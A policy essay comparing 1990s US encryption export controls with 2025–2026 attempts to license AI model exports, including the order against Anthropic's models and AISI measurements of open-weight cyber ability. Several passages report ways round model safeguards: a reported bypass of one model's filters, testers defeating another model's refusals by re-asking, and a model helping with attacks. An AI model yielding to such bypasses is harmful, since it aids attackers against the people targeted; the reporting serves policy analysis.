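Zimmermann's lawyer, Dubois (1996), in *News Release*, suggested several possible reasons why the case was dropped. Zimmermann might not have broken the law. The government might also have feared that a court would rule that posting software on an American site was not an export, or that the export law was unconstitutional. Dubois warned readers that exporting encryption was still illegal, and the prosecutor, William Keane, agreed. McCullagh (1996), in *Zimmermann case is dropped*, quotes Keane telling the press, "I caution people against concluding the Internet is now free for export."

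According to the National Research Council, officials worried about how widely encryption would be used. Two copies of a good encryption program would not threaten national security, but 20 million might. Concern about wide use explains the investigation better than a goal of keeping PGP out of foreign hands, since copies were abroad almost at once. The export rules did not mention the number of users, so officials had to rely on a broad ban that also covered a single copy.

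Bruce Schneier's textbook *Applied Cryptography* included printed, working source code and came with a floppy disk containing the same code. The State Department ruled that the engineer Philip Karn could export the book but not the disk, and he sued. Critics objected that terrorists could type in the code from the book. The National Research Council answers that typing in the code takes work and can introduce mistakes, and that governments deny things to an adversary by using several obstacles, none of which has to be perfect.

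That is a fair point about one person with one book, but a group can share the typing or use a scanner. In June 1997 Zimmermann's company published the source code of PGP 5.0 in 12 volumes totalling 6,000 pages. The Irish Times' *Publish and be scanned* describes how activists bought the books and took them to Norway to scan. They proofread the result and posted it on a University of Oslo website by mid-August.

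The restriction on electronic copies meant about two months of tedious work for these volunteers, and less work for people with fewer scruples. *PGP 5.0 Source Code Exported* (1997), published in the computer security newsletter *Cipher*, mentions that someone had already posted the code on a Dutch site without claiming that the export was legal. It also expresses uncertainty about whether any court had approved the printed-book method.

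### Counting the foreign products

American companies complained that the rules only sent customers to foreign competitors. To test this, the American security firm Trusted Information Systems began surveying foreign encryption products in 1993. It had found 450 by the time it briefed the National Research Council, and 656 from 29 countries by December 1997.

*Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues, 1999) updated the survey and found 805 products from 35 countries outside the United States. Britain had 139 and Germany 104. Japan's total had risen from 6 to 18 in less than two years, and six countries, including Estonia, Iceland and Turkey, had joined the list. At least 167 of the products used ciphers stronger than the 56-bit government standard.

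Americans for Computer Privacy, which campaigned for looser rules, paid for part of the 1999 survey. The funding does not make the count wrong, but a count of products is a crude measure of what foreigners could use. Trusted Information Systems had a brochure for every product it listed but had obtained fewer than a tenth of the products.

When the National Research Council read some of those brochures, it found bad designs. A British product accepted a one-character key, and an Israeli one had a "super-password" known to the vendor. But American products were not obviously better. A magazine reviewer with no training in cryptography got into files protected by four of eight popular programs in less than two hours. Hoffman and colleagues also judged foreign and American products comparable on average.

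The more serious weakness of the surveys is that most people don't buy encryption separately. They use whatever comes with their browser, word processor or operating system. A January 1996 study by the Commerce Department and the NSA found no general-purpose software with encryption from any foreign manufacturer. Someone in Germany could easily buy a separate encryption program, but would have had trouble finding a German alternative to Windows.

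Foreign companies had started to exploit this gap by the late 1990s. Hoffman and colleagues cite Brokat, a German firm that entered internet banking by offering stronger encryption than German banks could get in Netscape's or Microsoft's browsers. Within about four years it had half of the European market. Encryption made up at most a tenth of its revenue, so the export rules had helped it win other software business too.

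### The case that the controls gained time

The best defence of the controls comes from the National Research Council's report, which recommended relaxing them but agreed with supporters that they had slowed the use of encryption around the world. Kenneth Dam, a former deputy secretary of state, chaired the report's committee, which included people from intelligence, law and computer science.

They argue that most foreign customers would go without strong encryption if Washington kept it out of American products. American companies made over half of the world's information technology sales, and very few foreign firms offered everyday software with encryption built in. A determined user could download PGP, but companies seldom wanted to depend on free software that no established vendor supported.

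The strongest evidence is probably how American companies sold their products. Netscape offered two versions of its browser. The one in shops supported 128-bit keys, but the downloadable one had to meet the export limit because foreigners could download it too. Many more Americans used the weaker version because it was easier to get. Microsoft shipped a version of Windows NT worldwide with a 40-bit module. American customers could replace the module with a stronger one, but the committee expected that many wouldn't bother.

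The FBI also told the committee that the controls might well have reduced the number of encryption products on sale in the United States and slowed their spread. No law limited what Americans could buy, but the Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Technology* explains that the Clinton administration deliberately used export rules to influence the domestic market, knowing that most companies would not pay to develop two versions of a product.

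As late as 2001, the Department of Commerce argued that the controls could still be "very effective" because a core group of companies supplied much of the world's encryption. It added that the countries gaining the ability to make sophisticated products mostly shared American security concerns.

None of this shows how long the delay was. Supporters pointed out that much of the foreign traffic they intercepted was unencrypted, but most Americans didn't encrypt their messages either, so people everywhere may not have cared much about security. However, the export rules had weakened American products too, which may partly explain why Americans didn't encrypt. The committee concluded that indifference and the controls were probably both responsible, which seems right, so the controls probably don't account for the whole delay.

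The export controls also did little against the governments the NSA most wanted to listen to. Major powers designed their own ciphers, and some foreign targets already used encryption that nobody could break in practice. The controls mainly affected companies, ordinary people, and any criminals and smaller governments that relied on commercial products.

### The retreat

The government relaxed the rules in stages. In December 1996, the Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) moved commercial encryption to the Commerce Department's list, but the bureau, now the Bureau of Industry and Security, kept many of the old restrictions. The Congressional Research Service's *Encryption Export Controls* points out that officials still did not have to consider foreign availability. Companies had won the transfer to Commerce, but not the foreign-availability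 rule that most attracted them to its list.

The new policy let companies export 56-bit products if they promised to develop key recovery within two years, and products of any strength if they already had it. Key recovery gives a third party a way to unlock a message so that police can read it when necessary. Like the Clipper Chip, it appealed to law enforcement much more than to customers. Some foreign governments and security companies told buyers that all American encryption came with a back door, according to an advisory committee's report that Hoffman and colleagues quote.

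In 1998 the administration let companies export 56-bit products after a single government review, without having to promise key recovery. It also sought to limit foreign suppliers through international agreement. That December, the 33 countries of the Wassenaar Arrangement agreed to review exports of mass-market encryption with keys longer than 64 bits, which their earlier rules had exempted. This was the obvious remedy for foreign availability, but it did not cover programmers in countries outside the arrangement or remove software already on the internet.

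Nine months later, in September 1999, Washington announced that it would give up most of its own restrictions and let companies export products with keys of any length to most customers after a technical review. Businesses and privacy groups thought the first draft of the rules was too narrow, so officials broadened it. The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), published on January 14, put the policy into effect. It also let people post published source code on the internet without waiting for permission, as long as they notified the bureau. Exports to seven countries that the United States accused of sponsoring terrorism remained restricted.

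By then, foreign products were multiplying, online shops needed encryption, and a federal appeals court had ruled in May 1999 that the licensing rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint. It is hard to say which of these pressures mattered most.

Later changes loosened the controls further. In October 2000 the government simplified exports to 23 countries, including the members of the European Union. After the attacks of September 11, 2001, Senator Judd Gregg called for new controls on encryption but found little support. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2002) then let companies export mass-market products with keys longer than 64 bits to most destinations without a licence, after a 30-day review.

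### The weak ciphers that stayed behind

The American export limits continued to do damage after the government relaxed them in 2000. When a browser opens a secure connection to a website, the two computers first agree on a cipher. In the 1990s, the standards for these connections included deliberately weak "export-grade" ciphers that met the limits. Many server operators never switched these ciphers off after the rules changed.

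In March 2015, researchers announced FREAK, a set of bugs in several popular browsers that let an attacker who could intercept a connection force it to use export-grade encryption. Logjam, disclosed that May, had a similar effect but came from a flaw in the security standard itself, so it affected all modern browsers. DROWN, disclosed in March 2016, put modern connections at risk if the server also supported an obsolete standard from the 1990s, even if nobody used the old standard any more.

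Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015) scanned the internet for servers vulnerable to FREAK, and Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues (2015) did the same for Logjam in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*. The table shows the share of secure web servers at risk when researchers disclosed each weakness.

| Weakness | All secure web servers | Servers with certificates that browsers trust | The million most popular domains |
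|---|---|---|---|
| FREAK, March 2015 | 26.3% | 36.7% | 9.6% |
| Logjam, May 2015 | Not given | 3.4% | 8.4% |
| DROWN, March 2016 | 33% | 22% | 25% |

Email was exposed as well. Adrian and colleagues found that 14.8 percent of the mail servers they checked were vulnerable to Logjam.

Many operators responded quickly, cutting the share of browser-trusted servers exposed to FREAK from 36.7 to 6.5 percent within about a week. Others were slower, and Durumeric and colleagues still had the websites of the US Senate and MIT on their list on March 10. Threatpost later quoted one of the researchers as saying that about 1 percent of servers still supported the weak ciphers behind Logjam. By 2019 the share exposed to DROWN had fallen to about 1.2 percent.

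These figures count servers that an attacker could have exploited, not thefts. The researchers who found DROWN had no reason to think anyone had used it before its disclosure. Programmers' mistakes and neglected servers were also to blame, since the weak ciphers would have been harmless if everyone had removed them in 2000. But the ciphers were there because of the export rules. Juraj Somorovsky, one of DROWN's discoverers, made this point in an announcement from Ruhr-Universität Bochum, which called the problem a "shameful leftover" of the 1990s.

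### The price of the delay

The 40-bit agreement dates from 1992 and the general relaxation from 2000, so the controls shaped mass-market software for about eight years. They probably kept many people from using strong encryption, mostly because American companies dominated the market and customers accepted whatever came with their software. This advantage could not last, and by 2016 encryption was available for sale or free download all over the world, according to *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products* (Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar, 2016).

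Nobody has reliably estimated what the delay cost American business. The National Research Council put the affected market at between a few hundred million and many tens of billions of dollars a year. The Business Software Alliance, which now lobbies for open-weight models, said in 1993 that $6 billion to $9 billion of revenue was at risk. Another trade association cited known losses of $160 million that year. Lost sales are hard to identify because a foreign customer may never have asked an American company for a price.

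The State Department delayed a licence for an American bank's branch in China because of the country's human rights record, and a Swiss firm got the contract. Another company waited more than a year for permission to use its own software with its foreign offices, although officials had told it that approval would be routine. Small firms without export lawyers were the most likely to leave encryption out of their products altogether. This left their American customers with less protection, although the rules were supposed to affect only foreigners.

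A licence rule for model weights might delay the spread of leading models for longer than licensing delayed the spread of encryption, because far fewer organisations can train a leading model than could write an encryption program. But it would not stop people from downloading the models that Chinese companies already publish.

The kind of delay that helped the NSA would also be less useful against AI misuse. The agency could tolerate a few foreigners with PGP as long as most people sent readable messages. The encryption controls worked best on people who used whatever software came with their computers, and did little to stop people who were willing to spend two months scanning books. A single determined group with a capable model, however, could be enough to cause an engineered pandemic.

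## Export licences for AI models in 2025 and 2026

The United States has twice tried to require export licences for AI models. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule covering the weights of the most powerful closed models, but the next administration dropped it before any company had to comply. In June 2026 the Commerce Department imposed a licence requirement on one company, Anthropic, and withdrew it after 18 days. Neither measure restricted weights that a developer had chosen to publish.

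### The AI Diffusion Rule

The Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, or AI Diffusion Rule, mostly concerned exports of advanced chips. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Regulatory Framework for the Responsible Diffusion* (2025), it also required a licence to export the weights of closed models trained with at least 10²⁶ operations (arithmetic steps). Companies based in the United States and 18 partners, including Britain and Japan, could usually move such weights without a licence if they stored them securely and kept them out of countries under an American arms embargo. Almost everyone else could expect to be refused a licence.

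Published weights were exempt because the export rules don't cover published software and technology, according to National Law Review's *The Parting Blow* (2025). As a matter of policy, the bureau also judged that, for the time being, the economic and social benefits of open models outweighed their risks.

The exemption also covered closed models that were less powerful than the best open one, even if their training had passed the threshold. If somebody published a model trained with 3 × 10²⁶ operations, for example, companies could freely export the weights of a closed model trained with 2 × 10²⁶. Officials reasoned that nobody would bother to steal a weaker model when a stronger one was free. In 1996, encryption companies had asked without success for export controls to take foreign availability into account. This rule did so automatically, so a Chinese company could loosen American controls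 by publishing a more powerful open model.

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *AI Diffusion Rule* (2025) also set security conditions for foreign data centres that wanted approved status. The centres had to keep controlled weights on dedicated devices and restrict any connection through which someone could extract the weights in six months or less. None of these conditions applied to intentional publication, so a company had to protect its weights from thieves but could post them online itself. That makes sense as a way to protect a national lead, since companies seldom give away their best models, but less sense as a way to stop criminals from misusing them.

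Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply with the rule, but two days before the deadline the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) said the requirements would have stifled innovation and offended dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Under Secretary Jeffery Kessler told enforcement staff not to apply the rule, and the bureau promised a replacement. Thirteen months later, officials alarmed about a particular model sent its developer a private letter.

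### The order to Anthropic

Anthropic announced two versions of the same model, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, on June 9, 2026. Fable 5 was for the public and passed questions about subjects such as cybersecurity and biology to another model, Opus 4.8. Mythos 5 lacked some of those safeguards, and Anthropic intended it for the vetted defenders in Project Glasswing.

At 5:21 p.m. on June 12, Anthropic received a letter from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. The company now needed a licence to give any foreign national access to either model, even someone living in the United States or working for Anthropic. It could not check every user's nationality at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

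The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had reported a way round Fable 5's safeguards, according to MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026). Anthropic played down the finding in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), saying it understood that the method essentially consisted of asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, the model had found a few minor, already known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. It also said that testers had spent thousands of hours attacking the safeguards before release without finding a method that worked broadly.

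Anthropic had an interest in making the problem sound small. But officials had given the company only verbal evidence and published none, so outsiders could not judge who was right. According to a headline in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*, the administration blamed Anthropic's "recklessness".

Anthropic's broader objection is more persuasive. The company doubts that any developer can make a model whose safeguards can never be bypassed, and it warned that requiring this of everyone would "essentially halt all new model deployments". It said officials should be able to block unsafe releases, but through a process set out in law and based on technical facts.

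Lawyers call this kind of message an "is-informed" letter, because it informs a company that it needs a licence. The Commerce Department has used such letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular Chinese customers. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes this letter's breadth as unprecedented, since it covered every foreigner in the world. It also notes speculation that the administration was singling out Anthropic, which was already in a dispute with the Pentagon.

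Talks began at once. Wingrove and Metz (2026), in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 AI model cleared by U.S. for wider use*, report that co-founder Tom Brown met Lutnick while Dario Amodei took a less active part to reduce friction. Lutnick wrote again on June 26, exempting "certain trusted partners" and their foreign employees, along with Anthropic's own foreign staff, from the licence requirement for Mythos 5, but Fable 5 remained offline.

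Mythos 5 therefore came back before Fable 5, although it had fewer safeguards. Anthropic could name everyone who would use Mythos 5, while hundreds of millions of people had access to Fable 5, and officials apparently trusted a list of users more than a filter.

Also on June 26, OpenAI said it would first offer its new model, GPT-5.6, only to partners the government had approved. OpenAI had not received a licence order, but it had seen what happened to Anthropic.

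On June 30 Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Anthropic said it would bring Fable 5 back with new filters that blocked more cybersecurity tasks. Some ordinary coding and debugging would go to Opus 4.8 until the company could make the filters more precise. It also said it would:

- give the government access to future models and their safeguards before release;
- share information about misuse and about ways round its safeguards;
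- set aside resources for joint research;
- work with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others on a common way to judge how serious such a bypass is.

Fox Business could not determine which of these changes, if any, had persuaded officials. Mythos 5 also remained under some informal control. Anthropic no longer needed a licence to offer the model to more partners at home and abroad, but it said it would coordinate with the government on doing so.

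The order took effect faster than any of the encryption controls. It also deprived American defenders of Mythos 5 for two weeks and led Anthropic to promise the kind of early access that the administration's June executive order had only encouraged. It is unknown whether the order prevented any attack. It probably prevented very little if, as Anthropic claimed, other public models could do what Fable 5 did in the demonstration.

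### The disputed legal grounds

Lutnick relied on two powers, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). One is a section of the Export Control Reform Act that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a regulation that lets the Commerce Department require a licence when there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach the military intelligence services of countries such as China and Russia.

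It is doubtful that a model counts as a controlled item. The regulations define technology as information required to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. The AI Diffusion Rule had avoided part of this difficulty by naming model weights as a controlled item.

A second doubt is whether using a model over the internet counts as an export. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, which are still on its website, the Bureau of Industry and Security said that remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code changes hands. The Diffusion Rule's conditions for data centres had also allowed customers to use controlled models through a programming interface. Congress was considering a bill, the Remote Access Security Act, to give the bureau power over remote access, which Mayer Brown takes as a sign that the bureau did not already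 have it. The bill is some evidence of this, but weaker than the bureau's own opinions, because legislators sometimes write down a power that an agency already has.

The order's weakest point is probably its geographical reach. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave officials some factual basis for worrying about foreign military intelligence. But that worry applies to particular countries, and the order also shut out a Canadian programmer.

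Legion LegalTech, an American legal software company, sued in Washington on June 23 and asked a federal judge to vacate the order, as The Next Web (2026) reported. The company had built its platform around Fable 5 and employed developers who worked remotely from Canada. Legion said in its complaint that no export classification covered access to cloud-hosted models, according to TechRadar's *'Way out of line'*. MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US to undo Fable 5* (2026) adds that Legion accused the government of exceeding the Export Control Reform Act, among other laws.

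No court answered the question, because Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360* (2026), published by Spencer Fane, the firm whose lawyers represented Legion. Prosecutors had likewise closed the Zimmermann case without testing whether posting PGP was an export, and a Dutch appeals court never decided whether Fouchier's paper needed a licence. Short restrictions are hard to challenge because they tend to end before a judge reaches the main question. The Commerce Department could therefore send another such letter, and the recipient would have little more guidance than Anthropic had.

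Mayer Brown suggests that the department instead publish a temporary control with technical thresholds, so that every developer would know which models caused concern. This would at least end the suspicion that officials were singling out one company.

### When the weights are already out

Anthropic could obey the June order because both models were hosted. If it had published their weights on June 9, people could have downloaded copies before the letter arrived three days later, and Anthropic could not have recalled them.

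In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA models to researchers who applied for them. About a week later somebody posted a link to the weights on the forum 4chan, and people were soon running modified versions on their own computers. Meta asked websites to remove copies but could not retrieve the weights. In July it released Llama 2 for almost anyone to download. Requiring a licence for each foreign recipient would not have prevented the LLaMA leak, since any one person with a legitimate copy could leak the weights.

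American export policy most heavily restricts the developers best able to cooperate. A company that keeps its weights private can cut off a dangerous customer, and officials can order it to cut off everyone. If it publishes the weights, the export rules generally stop applying. No company is likely to give away its main product just to escape the Bureau of Industry and Security, but the rules still favour publishing weights over keeping them under control.

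### Kimi K3 and the argument over a ban

Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3 on July 27, 2026, and also published tools for running it efficiently. The model was the largest open-weight model so far, according to *Moonshot’s Kimi K3 triggers debate over US bans* (Feng, 2026). Moonshot has not disclosed which chips it used to train K3, but Alibaba's cloud division said its own chips could run the model, and a computing platform based on Huawei chips had also been adapted for it. Alibaba owns the newspaper that reported this. If the claims are right, limits on sales of Nvidia chips will not keep Chinese data centres from running K3, although they may still make the next model harder to train.

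Moonshot had announced the release in advance, so Washington was already debating a ban before anyone could download the weights. One idea was to make companies liable for hosting Chinese models. Lawfare reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said sanctions were "on the table". Industry signatories responded in a July 24 letter by asking the government to avoid "premature restrictions on open models", as quoted in ComplexDiscovery's *Open weights open questions*. There was still no general ban in early December, when the BSA was asking lawmakers to preserve access.

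The debate often treats two different restrictions as one. Banning the publication of American weights would delay attackers everywhere, if they could not get an equivalent elsewhere. As Amodei has argued, a ban on using Chinese weights in the United States would do little about misuse, but it might be worthwhile for other reasons, such as keeping hidden flaws out of government systems.

In *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, Hedlin (2026) opposes a ban on open-weight models. He proposes that the US government promise tens of billions of dollars to developers of American open models that meet set standards of performance and safety, and that agencies prefer such models when they need to run AI on their own machines. He also suggests that closed developers sell others the right to train on their models' outputs. He thinks China would find an American proposal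 for joint safety rules more credible if the United States had leading open models of its own that the rules would cover.

The bargaining argument is good, but the safety argument depends on research that has not yet succeeded. Hedlin expects American developers to find ways to remove dangerous abilities so that users cannot restore them. If developers published leading models before they could do this, the plan would put more capable weights into circulation sooner.

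### How far open models trail closed ones

The value of any American restriction depends on how soon someone else publishes an equally capable model. The best public estimate comes from Britain's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models. Its *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* (July 2026) concludes that leading open models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months on cyber skills. The institute had measured a gap of six to ten months for open models released between January and September 2025.

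The method is to find the closed model that an open one matches and count the months between their releases. AISI used two kinds of test.

The first was a set of 70 short tasks, such as finding and exploiting a flaw in a program. They ranged from work a technically minded beginner could do to work that needs more than ten years' experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. GLM-5.2, a Chinese open model from June 2026, did about as well as the best closed models from February, four months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro, another Chinese open model, matched a closed model released five months earlier.

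The second test was a simulated attack on a company network of about 20 machines. It had 32 steps and would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Each model made ten runs. GLM-5.2 got about as far as Opus 4.5, a closed model released just under seven months earlier. That gap is the upper end of the estimate. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had not been among the leaders in cyber skills, so DeepSeek's gap on this test was longer than the headline figure.

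AISI regards the network test as weaker evidence because it has fewer of these simulations than short tasks. The simulated company also had nobody defending it, so the results don't show what would happen against an alert security team. However, AISI made no special effort to get the best out of the open models, and thinks it slightly underestimated them. The models' safeguards did little to hinder the testers, who got round DeepSeek V4-Pro's occasional refusals by asking again.

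Price also matters to an attacker. A long run of the network test cost about $85 with either of the two closed Claude models, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2, and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. An attacker could make about 70 runs with DeepSeek for the price of one with a Claude model, which partly compensates for using a weaker model on tasks where repeated attempts help.

AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* had earlier put the general gap between open and closed models at four to eight months, using outside data. The two estimates are close. Both measure how old a closed model was when an open one caught up with it, so they are weak evidence of how long today's best model will stay ahead. Two closed models released in April 2026, Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, showed some of the largest gains in cyber ability that the institute had seen. If the gap stayed at four to seven months, open models would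 have matched them between August and November.

Kimi K3 came out about three months after those models. British and American government testers examined how far it could turn flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs code on web pages into working attacks. The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin* reports that it beat GLM-5.2 but was still well behind the best American models. This result is equally compatible with AISI's range and with a gap that had begun to widen. The testers also found that K3's safeguards did nothing to stop it from helping with attacks.

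### What five months would buy

An essay in Just Security that is sceptical of export controls concedes that they "may buy time". A simple example shows how much.

Suppose an American company plans to publish a model on January 1, 2027, that is unusually good at finding security holes, but a new licence rule prevents it. On June 1 a Chinese company publishes an equally capable model. The rule has delayed an attacker who would have used the American model by five months. Keeping it in force for another year adds no further delay, because the attacker already has the Chinese model.

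The time gained starts on the day the American company would have published and ends when an attacker can get an equivalent elsewhere or when the restriction ends, whichever comes first. Small changes in the assumptions alter the result considerably.

| Situation | Time gained |
|---|---|
| An equal foreign model follows in five months | Five months |
| The American company would have waited two months before publishing anyway | Three months |
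| Someone leaks the American weights after one month | One month |
| An equal open model is already available | None |
| The American company never meant to publish | None |
| The foreign developer holds its model back for another year, and nobody else publishes | Up to 17 months |

The leading American models are currently closed, and most of their developers never planned to publish them. Most of the capable open models are Chinese. A US licence rule would therefore affect few of today's most important models, though it could affect Meta, which plans to publish the next version of Muse Spark.

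Defenders gain from the 151 days only if software makers can repair flaws and customers can install the updates in that time. Suppose the company lets software makers use the hosted model from January 1, and they take 30 days to search their products for flaws and another 45 to write and test repairs. The updates go out on day 75, which leaves customers 76 days to install them before the Chinese model appears. A bank that installs updates within a month is safe from those flaws, but a factory that stops its machines for updates twice a year may not be. If the government also shut down the hosted model for two weeks during the search, as it did with Mythos 5, customers would have only 62 days.

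Some repairs take longer than five months even for capable organisations. Anthropic and OpenAI may take nearly seven months to replace the weakened cryptography in their systems, and most other companies that need to do the same have fewer engineers.

The example probably overstates the restriction's benefit slightly. It assumes that attackers need a single model as good as the American one, but Vidoc and Aisle found comparable flaws by running many weaker models together. It also leaves out any effect the rule has on the foreign developer's speed. NTIA warned in 2024 that restricting open weights could push investment and talent into other countries, which would shorten the wait for a comparable foreign model. Preventing foreign companies from training on the outputs of American models could lengthen that wait, but a rule about publishing weights does not prevent such training.

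### What Beijing could change

The largest change would be a decision by Beijing to hold models back. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, argues that the government can use legal or other means to stop Chinese companies from releasing weights, so it must have judged the risk of models such as GLM 5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable. Open releases have brought China attention and influence, and may bring its cloud companies more business. They also help companies that lack enough chips to serve every user themselves.

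In a speech in July, President Xi Jinping encouraged open source but also called for security and control. Webster thinks the government has not yet decided how to balance these aims. He doubts that fear of dissidents will lead to a crackdown, because the state already watches the internet closely and the most capable models need expensive hardware. He considers cyberattacks on Chinese interests a more plausible trigger.

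Two months later, on October 16, the commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models and agents. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) reports that the draft would cover deploying restricted models overseas, but foreigners could still use them through websites, apps and programming interfaces. The draft would exempt technology already made public through open-source releases or papers, and would simplify licensing for exports of open-source technology. The ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable. Until the final list takes effect, companies have to register exports of the listed technologies in advance, according to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI* (2026).

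The draft treats remote access in the opposite way to the American order to Anthropic, which restricted foreigners' use of a hosted model. For open weights, the difference between an exemption and a simplified licence could matter. Kimi K3 is already public and would apparently remain free of control. An unpublished successor might need a licence, which officials could refuse even if the process were simple. That would fit the tiered approach described by Cheung and Wang, in which the most sensitive models stay in China.

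Even a firm Chinese restriction would mainly delay criminals and small groups. China's own security services could still use the models, and developers in other countries, such as Mistral in France, might publish equivalents. But Chinese companies publish most of the leading open models, so one refusal by the Chinese government could cause a longer delay than any US licence rule. The clearest sign of a change would be a Chinese company announcing an open release, as Moonshot did with K3, and then not publishing the weights.

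## Is publishing code or weights protected speech?

Beijing could probably stop a Chinese company from releasing weights quickly. If Washington tried to block a release, it would have to expect a lawsuit under the First Amendment, which bars laws "abridging the freedom of speech". The outcome of that lawsuit is less certain than opponents of restriction often assume. They think courts settled in the 1990s that code is speech, but those courts settled much less than that, and the Supreme Court has never ruled on whether software, let alone weights, is speech.

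### Why courts distrust licences for speech

American law treats prior restraints on publication more harshly than punishment afterward. In *Near v. Minnesota* (1931), the Supreme Court said the chief purpose of press freedom is to prevent such restraints, though it allowed rare exceptions, such as for the sailing dates of troopships in wartime. In 1971 the government tried to stop two newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers, a classified history of the Vietnam War, and lost. Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, read that case as requiring the government to show that publication will surely cause "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage to our Nation or its people".

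A licence is milder than a ban, but a rule that requires one before someone may speak is still a prior restraint. The leading case began when a Baltimore cinema showed the film *Revenge at Daybreak* without submitting it to Maryland's censors. The state admitted that it would have licensed the film, but convicted the exhibitor anyway. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), the U.S. Supreme Court overturned the conviction. It accepted that a state could ask to see films in advance, but only on these conditions:

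- The censor has to prove that the law does not protect the film.
- Within a short, fixed period, the censor must either grant the licence or go to court to stop the showing.
- Any hold on the film before the court rules must be as brief as possible.
- The court must reach a final decision promptly.

Maryland set no deadline for its censors, and an exhibitor whose film they rejected had to sue. In the only case with known dates, the first court ruling took four months and the final one took six. The justices also thought that someone whose job is to censor will care less about free expression than a judge will. Maryland's highest court had overruled the censors in every reported case, which gave this view some support. In 1968 the U.S. Supreme Court rejected Chicago's film ordinance too, because officials could take 50 to 57 days and nothing guaranteed a quick court ruling afterwards.

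These safeguards apply to licences that depend on what someone wants to say. A city that requires permits for all large gatherings in a park, whatever their message, does not have to provide these safeguards.

### The hydrogen bomb article

Courts very rarely grant orders blocking publication, like the one the government sought over the Pentagon Papers, but in March 1979 Judge Robert Warren granted one against *The Progressive*. In *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (U.S. District Court for the Western District of Wisconsin, 1979), he thought the magazine's article could help a medium-sized country build a hydrogen bomb sooner by sparing it some dead ends, though he did not treat it as a do-it-yourself guide. He accepted that other countries might get the bomb eventually, but thought the time gained could be very important.

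He relied most on what he called the "disparity of risk". He reasoned that wrongly stopping the article would seriously damage press freedom, but a later court could correct the error, while wrongly allowing it might help bring about a nuclear war. He also noted that the Atomic Energy Act specifically prohibited disclosing such data, whereas the government had no comparable statute in the Pentagon Papers case.

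The order lasted about six months. On September 16 a Wisconsin newspaper, the *Madison Press Connection*, printed a letter from Chuck Hansen, a computer programmer who had worked out his own bomb design from public sources. The government then gave up the case, and the Seventh Circuit ended the appeal on October 1 in *United States v. Progressive, Inc* (1979). *The Progressive* published its article in November. No higher court reviewed Warren's reasoning.

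His point about irreversible mistakes applies well to weights, since a developer cannot recall them after release. But the United States had tested a hydrogen bomb 26 years earlier, so the weapon's power was already known. Mark and Scher, who favour restricting dangerous models, concede that no clear precedent allows a prior restraint based on speculative risks, even a risk to human survival. Congress has also passed nothing like the Atomic Energy Act for AI.

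### What the encryption cases decided

The government's own lawyers doubted its power over cryptography early on. In May 1978, less than a year after the Meyer letter, the Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch on the law, sent President Carter's science adviser an opinion titled *Constitutionality Under the First Amendment of ITAR Restrictions on Public Cryptography*. (ITAR, a set of arms export rules, covered encryption at the time.) The opinion concluded that requiring private researchers to get a licence to share cryptographic ideas was an unconstitutional prior restraint, because the rules lacked meaningful safeguards.

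After officials narrowed the rules, the Office of Legal Counsel reviewed them again in 1981. Its *Constitutionality of the Proposed Revision of the International Traffic in Arms Regulations* approved of requiring licences for exporters who arrange to help a foreign enterprise acquire or use technology, but warned that other uses of the rules could still be unconstitutional. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Constitutionality of Proposed Revisions of the Export Administration Regulations* adds that the government could cover far more conduct if it punished people afterwards instead of requiring licences beforehand. This advice is legally sound but of limited use for weights, because fining someone for publishing them does not remove the copies others have already made.

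These opinions did not bind the courts, and the government kept its licences. Three people then sued.

The engineer Philip Karn could export Bruce Schneier's book but not a disk containing the same code. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Memorandum of Points and Authorities* (1995) argued that judges could not review what belonged on the list of munitions, and that listing the disk did not restrict Karn's speech. The trial judge ruled for the government in 1996. The rules changed during Karn's appeal, and the appeals court sent the case back without deciding whether the disk was protected speech.

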